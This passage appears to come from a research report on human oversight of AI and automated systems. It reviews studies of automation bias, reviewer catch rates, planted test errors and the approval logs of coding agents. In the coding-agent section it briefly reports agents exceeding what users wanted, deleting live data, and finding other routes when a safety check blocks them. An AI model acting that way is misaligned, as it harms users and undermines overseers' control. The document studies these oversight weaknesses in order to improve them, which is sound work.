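The pay scheme also matters, because it rewarded the professionals for how well a chosen applicant had performed and not for fairness. The generic programs were more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%, although the researchers did not check this on a separate set of applicants. The professionals knew of the bias and could overrule it with one click, but had little reason to do so. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power and at least some of the knowledge they needed, but the pay scheme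 did nothing to encourage fitting intentions. Many real employers also reward results more reliably than fairness, so the pay scheme is a weakness of the experiment mainly if the aim is to learn what overseers could do under better conditions.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments make it easier to count errors, because researchers can plant a wrong diagnosis and see whether the doctor accepts it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

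| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by almost 37 percentage points. The AI product did not exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a program. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images, and radiologists might be less alert if only one suggestion in 200 were wrong.

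Other medical studies had similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine out of ten studies. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the program was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Part of this gap could arise because cases that are difficult for the program are also difficult for clinicians. A study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, provides stronger evidence because wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

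Expertise also helps outside medicine. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the online participants gave a wrong answer more often than the tutors did. This is some reason to expect a company's own engineers to do better than paid testers, though the radiologists' results are a reason not to expect too much.

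### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

A reviewer can catch many errors and still lower a system's accuracy by overruling correct outputs. Let *a* be the share of the system's outputs that are right, *d* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer corrects every error they catch, the combined accuracy is

*a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d*

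Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs. If the system is right 70% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 78.5%. If it is right 90% of the time, the reviewer lowers accuracy to 89.5%, and if it is right 99% of the time, to about 94.5%. Accuracy falls in the last two cases because a better system leaves the same reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

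Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If missing a brain bleed is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a hospital may want the reviewer even if total accuracy falls, but it should then budget for the extra scans.

A large body of experiments fits this arithmetic. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*:

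*g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S*

Here *M₁* and *M₂* are the average scores of the two groups, *S* is the typical spread of scores within a group, and *J* is a small correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means the first group's average is about half a standard deviation higher than the second's.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

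Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task but better than either alone on another, with the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. If so, people would have trouble overseeing systems that outperform them, because Bainbridge's "impossible task" would apply to deciding when to intervene as well as to checking the answer.

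The overall loss may depend on which experiments one includes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. That result could reasonably have raised hopes that newer AI and better-designed collaboration were solving the problem.

The most recent evidence doesn't support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and analyse the studies. By late October 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

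Only 171 of those results included how the AI performed alone, so the second figure is based on a small and possibly unusual part of the research. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Both analyses measure performance rather than how often reviewers catch errors, and many of the tasks involved no formal oversight. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, which suggests dividing the work between them. For example, a hospital might let a program measure a tumour and ask the doctor to judge whether the patient could survive surgery, instead of having both answer the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, since the experiments that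 divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Training doctors and practising with failures

An obvious way to help reviewers catch errors is to teach them that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the physicians.

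Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with a set containing errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on people who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

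The physicians in the trial were not immune after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a study of a course for general practitioners and internists, participants scored higher when they used AI after the course, but the researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of having AI.

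People may check an automated system more thoroughly if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been told about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only warned that the program could be wrong. Later, those who had experienced the failures looked at more of the information they needed to check a diagnosis. They still did not always check enough, and checking more did not guarantee that a person would reject a wrong diagnosis.

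This supports Bainbridge's advice to use simulators and the use of simulated emergencies in reactor operators' exams. But the experiment had only 24 participants, and they were tested soon after the training. Someone who sees a program fail in training and then succeed for ten months may stop checking it. Repeating the training would be a sensible precaution, though the experiment doesn't show how often it is needed.

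### Making people decide before they see the answer

Another remedy is to change when the reviewer sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to make meals lower in carbohydrates with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these obstacles, called cognitive forcing functions, than with ordinary explanations.

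*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the cognitive forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. In a workplace, people can often find a way around an annoying step. For example, a recruiter who must enter a score before seeing the program's score could type 50 every time.

Forcing people to think first also doesn't always work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent, and the methods worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.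 Making an independent judgment first probably helps most when the reviewer knows enough to judge well, but predicting violence is difficult even for specialists.

Doctors don't necessarily do better by making their own diagnosis before consulting an AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 American physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% and those who decided first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources such as medical databases. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did better by almost nine points.

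That trial measured how well physicians diagnosed with the help of a good AI, which scored about as well on its own. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the result doesn't show which order is better for catching them. It does show a drawback of making doctors decide first, because a delay that protects them from bad advice may also make them slower to accept good advice.

In the trial, physicians in the group that decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should keep the person and the AI from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

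### Explanations, pauses and warning lights

Explanations have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation can therefore be judged by whether it makes checking easier. For example, a link to the sentence in a contract that supports the AI's claim makes checking quick, while three paragraphs about why the claim is plausible give the reviewer more to read and may also make a wrong claim more convincing.

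The format of an AI's explanation matters too, although no format is reliably best. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats for radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade summary of the experiment, step-by-step reasoning produced the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But in *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning increased over-reliance among people judging tutoring decisions, and highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped radiologists because they can compare each step with the scan.

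A short pause can help if it comes at the right time. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), when people's trust in an AI assistant was high, the assistant made them pause before making a decision, which reduced over-reliance. The experiments had only about 20 or 30 people per condition. A coding agent that forced a pause before every command would be too frustrating to use, so the method depends on a good way to choose when to pause.

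*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, three of them with faulty recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three AI models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points.

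The trial gave the physicians both aids at once, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because a general accuracy figure can't be used to identify which three recommendations are wrong. Using an automatic check to direct people's attention is more promising than asking them to inspect everything, but it brings back the problem in Anthropic's experiment. If the light is green for a wrong recommendation, physicians may examine it even less closely than they would without a light.

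### Holding reviewers accountable

Accountability might make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of these problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions. An employer that holds reviewers accountable for clearing a queue would instead give them a reason to work quickly.

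The method was less successful with professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Making the pilots externally accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because professionals already feel accountable. Pilots who reported feeling responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers had not assigned this sense of responsibility, so conscientious pilots may simply have felt more responsible and also checked more.

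In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over their decisions when the stakes were higher, but they did not become significantly better at judging when to rely on the AI. They also showed a tendency to defer more to wrong advice. The testers in Anthropic's experiment might have caught far more if the code had been theirs, but worry can also make a person defer to the apparent expert.

Legal accountability can push people towards agreement as well. Mock-jury studies suggest that doctors may fare worse in court if they disagreed with a program that turned out to be right. Accountability is therefore more likely to help when reviewers answer for how they examined each case, including those where they agreed with the AI, than when they answer only for overrides.

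### Planted test cases

Airport security uses software to keep screeners alert to rare dangers. The software inserts images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray pictures that screeners see during ordinary work. When a screener flags or misses one of these images, the software reveals that it was a test. This measures the screener's catch rate and gives immediate feedback, which screeners seldom get from real work because nobody may ever discover a knife they missed.

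People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

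In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them, and don't necessarily lose the ability to see them. Someone who has answered "nothing" 99 times needs stronger evidence to give a different answer. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterward, people kept a better standard for reporting targets while targets were rare and they had no feedback.

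Making people more willing to raise an alarm also produces more false alarms, which at an airport means opening more bags.

The findings also suggest that planting a few bad cases may not be enough to keep people alert. The invented wholesaler's reviewers see 180 actions a day, of which about one every three days is harmful. Planting four false payments a day would raise the share of bad cases from about 0.2% to only 2.4%. People miss many targets in visual searches when targets are that rare. The four cases would still be useful for measuring the catch rate over a few weeks. To improve the catch rate, the company could start each shift with a five-minute exercise in which half the payments are fraudulent and reviewers learn the answer after each one.

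Reading a payment or a shell command is different from searching a picture, so the company would need to test whether the exercise works. It could give the exercise to a random half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches during ordinary work.

### Experienced staff with real authority

Laboratory tasks probably underestimate experienced staff in some ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised medical trials use written cases. A doctor at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. A programmer who knows a project may recognise at once that an agent should not touch a particular folder. People who use the same system for months can also learn its typical mistakes, which nobody can do in an hour-long experiment.

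Other features of experiments make reviewers look better than they may be at work. Researchers often plant errors in a quarter or half of the cases, because waiting for rare ones would take too long. Participants also know they are being watched, and they usually have only one task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress that people who supervise agents are normally trying to do their own work at the same time. They propose training people to recognise fatigue and rotating them between duties. These ideas are sensible, but the paper argues for them from other research and does not test them.

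Experienced professionals can miss automation errors even in a realistic setting. In the flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, nearly all the pilots who received a false message about an engine fire shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no sign of a fire. The simulator could reproduce the cockpit very well, but it could not reproduce a career of flying with the same automation or the inquiry that would follow a needless shutdown.

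A reviewer's authority is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching an error helps only if the available interventions work. Experiments usually make intervening trivial, because a participant can reject any output with a click. At work, rejecting an output may mean delaying an operation, contradicting a senior colleague or explaining a missed deadline. A nurse who would reject a program's dose in an experiment might give that dose on a ward if the consultant had already approved it.

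Experiments can also underestimate how well oversight works when reviewers have more authority. A senior engineer who notices three suspicious commands can switch off the agent for everyone and demand a repair, while a paid tester can only reject the next request. Counting decisions on single cases misses that benefit. A hospital or software company could learn more by planting errors during normal work, with safeguards to prevent harm, and recording whether people who notice an error report it, who has to agree before the system stops, and how long that takes.

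## How often people intervene in deployed systems

Usage records cover far more cases than any experiment, and they capture people doing their real jobs. However, they rarely show whether an intervention was right, or whether someone failed to intervene when they should have.

### What coding agents' logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used logs from Claude Code to study how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

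Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, including two that Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed the setting because it annoyed them. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

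The two trends are also linked by how approval works. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt. Without prompts, users can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if users paid no more attention than before.

The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. The comparison may therefore partly reflect differences between heavy and casual users rather than changes in the same people over time.

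Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

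The agent also stops on its own to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

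Anthropic's finding that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it doesn't seem to hold for every group of users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in about 4.5%. These developers are early adopters and may give clearer instructions than most people, which could explain the difference. The two research teams may also differ in which stops they count as questions.

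Baumann and colleagues also counted pushback, their term for when a user waits for the agent to finish and then corrects it, rejects its work or reports a failure. This happened after about 46% of prompts. The measured rate of intervention in coding agents therefore depends on what counts as intervention. In this study, people intervened in about one turn in twenty if only interruptions count, and in half of all turns if pushback counts as well.

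### Permission prompts and flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting a larger piece of work.

The 97% covers only the requests that still reached a person. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Nearly half had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

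That month Anthropic began making auto mode, its automated check, the default. Cursor, a rival coding tool, uses a similar check that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Most of these blocks don't reach the user, because the agent often finds another way to proceed, and only about 7% of chats include any interruption. Approval rates from such products will be hard to compare with older rates, since people now see only a small and unusual selection of the agent's actions.

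To support the change, Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

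Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised, and people who switched to auto mode before it was the default may have differed from other users in their skills, projects or backups. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. In a hypothetical case where each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4% even though both modes did equal harm.

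Anthropic could have made a fairer comparison by switching the default for a random half of its users and comparing the share of all sessions that were harmful in each half. The published result still has some value because it is in the same direction as the result of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. But the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents.

The check also misses actions that people catch. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

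### Has attention moved, or has it gone?

One reading of these records is that people have moved their attention to where it matters. They approve routine commands with little scrutiny but argue about plans, interrupt more as they gain experience, and correct about half of what the agent does. Data on Anthropic's own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that people can intervene less without getting worse results.

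The other reading is that people have stopped paying attention to the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

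The survey has limits. The developers described their own habits, and the sample is not representative. Approving one type of action without close review could also be sensible if that type is reading files. Developers who use agents most heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more quickly. The survey is still useful because it asked the same people about both kinds of review.

Both readings are probably right, but about different risks. Developers do seem to review plans and finished code, so they can see a badly designed feature and reverse it. That review does not protect them against a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password, because neither leaves a trace in the code. The approval prompt may be the only point at which a person could intervene in those actions, and people approve nearly all of the prompts.

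Frequent corrections don't guarantee good code. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code as when they shared the writing with it. Yet a scanning tool found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code, compared with 0.15 in the jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users seem to have corrected the errors they could see and missed problems that take expertise to notice.

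Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more freedom. The developers wanted more than reliability, and over half of the responses called for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo what agents had done. These features make sense for developers who know they won't read every prompt.

### How a driverless car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely help their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026) and the other six replied by letter, and Waymo's reply explains the process in some detail.

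A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it may need to go around. It sometimes sends one even when it could proceed confidently without help. The system looks for an available human assistant whom the company has certified for that type of request. The assistant might check whether the cabin is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the suggestion. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for another car.

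Assistants therefore supervise by exception, almost always stepping in when a car requests help rather than watching particular cars and deciding when to intervene. A car that misjudges a situation with high confidence may never request help. A separate American team handles collisions, the police and other difficult events.

According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers. Intervention could therefore be measured by at least three rates: how often cars request help, how often a person answers, and how often the answer changes what the car does. Waymo has published none of them, but its staffing figures are enough to estimate a rough limit.

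Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide this many seconds of work per ride:

*70 × 7 × 24 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds*

The true average must be lower, because assistants spend part of their time waiting and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions. Still, the limit rules out the suspicion that assistants are secretly driving these cars one at a time. If an average ride lasts 15 minutes, which is a guess, each assistant would have to watch between eight and nine rides at once to cover them all.

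But 106 seconds is a loose limit. If each answered request took 20 seconds, there could be up to five per ride, or only one every hundred rides. It is also an average, so a few rides could have taken up ten minutes of somebody's time.

### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, presents replies from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, none of which disclosed how often its remote assistants help. The omission matters most for Tesla, whose staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so a count of its interventions would have to separate advice from driving.

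The inquiry also asked how long a message takes to travel between car and assistant. No federal standard sets a limit, and the answers varied:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | Not stated |
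| Zoox | Not stated | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that these workers may not know American road rules, that distance adds delay, and that foreign centres are harder to protect against hackers. All the companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

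Waymo disputes much of the criticism. In a letter, it argues that delay depends more on network quality than on distance, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Its assistants abroad learn the road rules of the places they serve, retrain every six months and don't handle the most complex cases. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the assistance programme in 2025. The company also said that requests per mile have fallen over time, that the raw number doesn't show how well the car drives, and that publishing it would help competitors.

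Waymo has the stronger argument about delay. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres during the extra 100 milliseconds of delay from using an assistant abroad. If the assistant takes five seconds to read the scene and answer, the car travels 67 metres, so the answer would come too late to prevent a collision wherever the assistant was. The delay would matter far more for remote driving, which Waymo doesn't use.

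Its case for secrecy is weaker. If cars resolve most requests without help, that is a reason to publish the number of requests that people answered. May Mobility makes a better objection in its letter, that companies measure these sessions differently, so their figures would not be comparable. A regulator could fix this by defining an answered request and, if necessary, collecting the figures in confidence.

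### Police and prison risk scores

Spain's police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form, and the program assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. According to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), police had made more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007.

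Officers can change the risk level VioGén assigns, but reportedly leave it alone 95% of the time. Many sources repeat this figure, but it seems to have few origins. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, takes it from a 2014 study, as does AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits it to Eticas. Officials gave about the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, but it isn't clear whether they had newer data.

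The rate also covers disagreement in only one direction. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain that an officer could raise the level but not lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it, and the records would count this as agreement.

Sanz Gallardo attributes the high acceptance to heavy workloads, to the ready-made protection measures attached to each level, and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. These explanations are reasonable, but officers may also have left scores unchanged because they looked carefully and agreed, and a count of unchanged scores doesn't show which happened.

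The Star reports that a judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the program had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of all assessed women killed since 2007.

Women rated in the two lowest risk levels accounted for 55 of the 98 reviewed killings, but most women receive a low rating. About 80% of active cases in the region of Navarre were in those two levels, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). If that share is typical of the country, the other 20% of cases accounted for 44% of the reviewed killings, and a woman in the higher levels was about three times as likely to be killed as one in the lower levels. The score is therefore informative, but it leaves many women in danger with little protection, and officers could have raised those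 women's risk level.

Spain has since replaced the program with VioGén 2. The new system and its protocol, in force since June 2025, drop the lowest risk level, draw on more databases and make it harder for a high rating to fall quickly. The 95% figure predates these changes and may no longer describe what officers do.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates, among other things, a prisoner's risk of reoffending. About 100 staff validators decide whether the risk level it assigns fits the case. An official told AlgorithmWatch that validators agree with the tool in 95% of cases or more (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

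A 2014 evaluation gives some evidence of how often this tool is wrong. The tool had rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. About 82% of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Together these figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, the tool would therefore rate about 383 who would not reoffend as medium or high risk, and about 25 who would reoffend as low risk. Validators who change 5% of ratings would make 50 changes, so even if every change were right, most of these mismatches would remain.

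The calculation shows that a 95% agreement rate is no evidence of a 5% error rate, but it doesn't prove that the validators are careless. A prisoner with a one-in-five chance of reoffending may deserve a medium rating even though he probably won't reoffend, and nobody can know in advance which prisoners the tool has misjudged. The tool has also changed since 2014, and Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports that an external audit in 2023 found its predictions robust.

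Agreement is lower in Canadian prisons, where the final security level matches the rating scale 75% of the time, according to a statement on openparliament.ca (2023). But more overrides are not necessarily better. The American study *Risk Assessment Overrides* found that predictions did not improve when officers replaced a tool's risk level with their own.

### Clinical alerts

Doctors and nurses override some systems most of the time. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of prescription warnings.

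Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a more modern system that uses machine learning to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over two years at five American hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, although clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest.

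Override rates probably depend a good deal on whether it is easier to accept a system's output or reject it. Spanish police officers can accept a VioGén score with no effort, but changing it means making a judgment they may have to defend. Clinicians can dismiss a sepsis alert with a click, while acting on it means more work. The difference in override rates is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are more vigilant than the officers. Habitually dismissing alerts is also as dangerous as habitually approving a system's output.

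### What a low override rate means

The override rate depends on the same three quantities as the accuracy of a reviewed system: the share of outputs that are right (*a*), the catch rate (*d*) and the share of right outputs wrongly changed (*f*). It is

*(1 − a) × d + a × f*

Two systems can have the same override rate but very different numbers of wrong final decisions. If a system is right 95% of the time and the overseer corrects every error and changes nothing else, the override rate is 5% and no final decisions are wrong. If the system is right only 80% of the time, and the overseer corrects a fifth of the errors and wrongly changes 1.25% of the correct outputs, the override rate is still 5%, but 17 out of every 100 final decisions are wrong.

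An organisation needs separate estimates of the three quantities. Rechecking the overrides shows how many were justified, but the missed errors are among the cases the overseer accepted. A second reviewer therefore also has to check a random sample of accepted cases, without seeing the system's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Where it is safe, the organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors.

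Risk scores are harder to check, because the response to a score changes the outcome. If the police guard a woman rated high risk and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Spain could learn more by having officers, in a random sample of cases, record their own estimate before seeing the score. If 95% of these estimates matched the program's, the officers' usual agreement with it would look like real judgment, but if only 70% matched, many officers would probably be deferring to it.

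### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The catch rate can also change as people get used to a system. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study from four Polish clinics by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. The clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Doctors used it for some patients and not for others.

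The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex.

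An obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to search for them. If so, this is the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted. Three months seems short for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so they may have lost the habit of searching actively, which would presumably be easier to restore.

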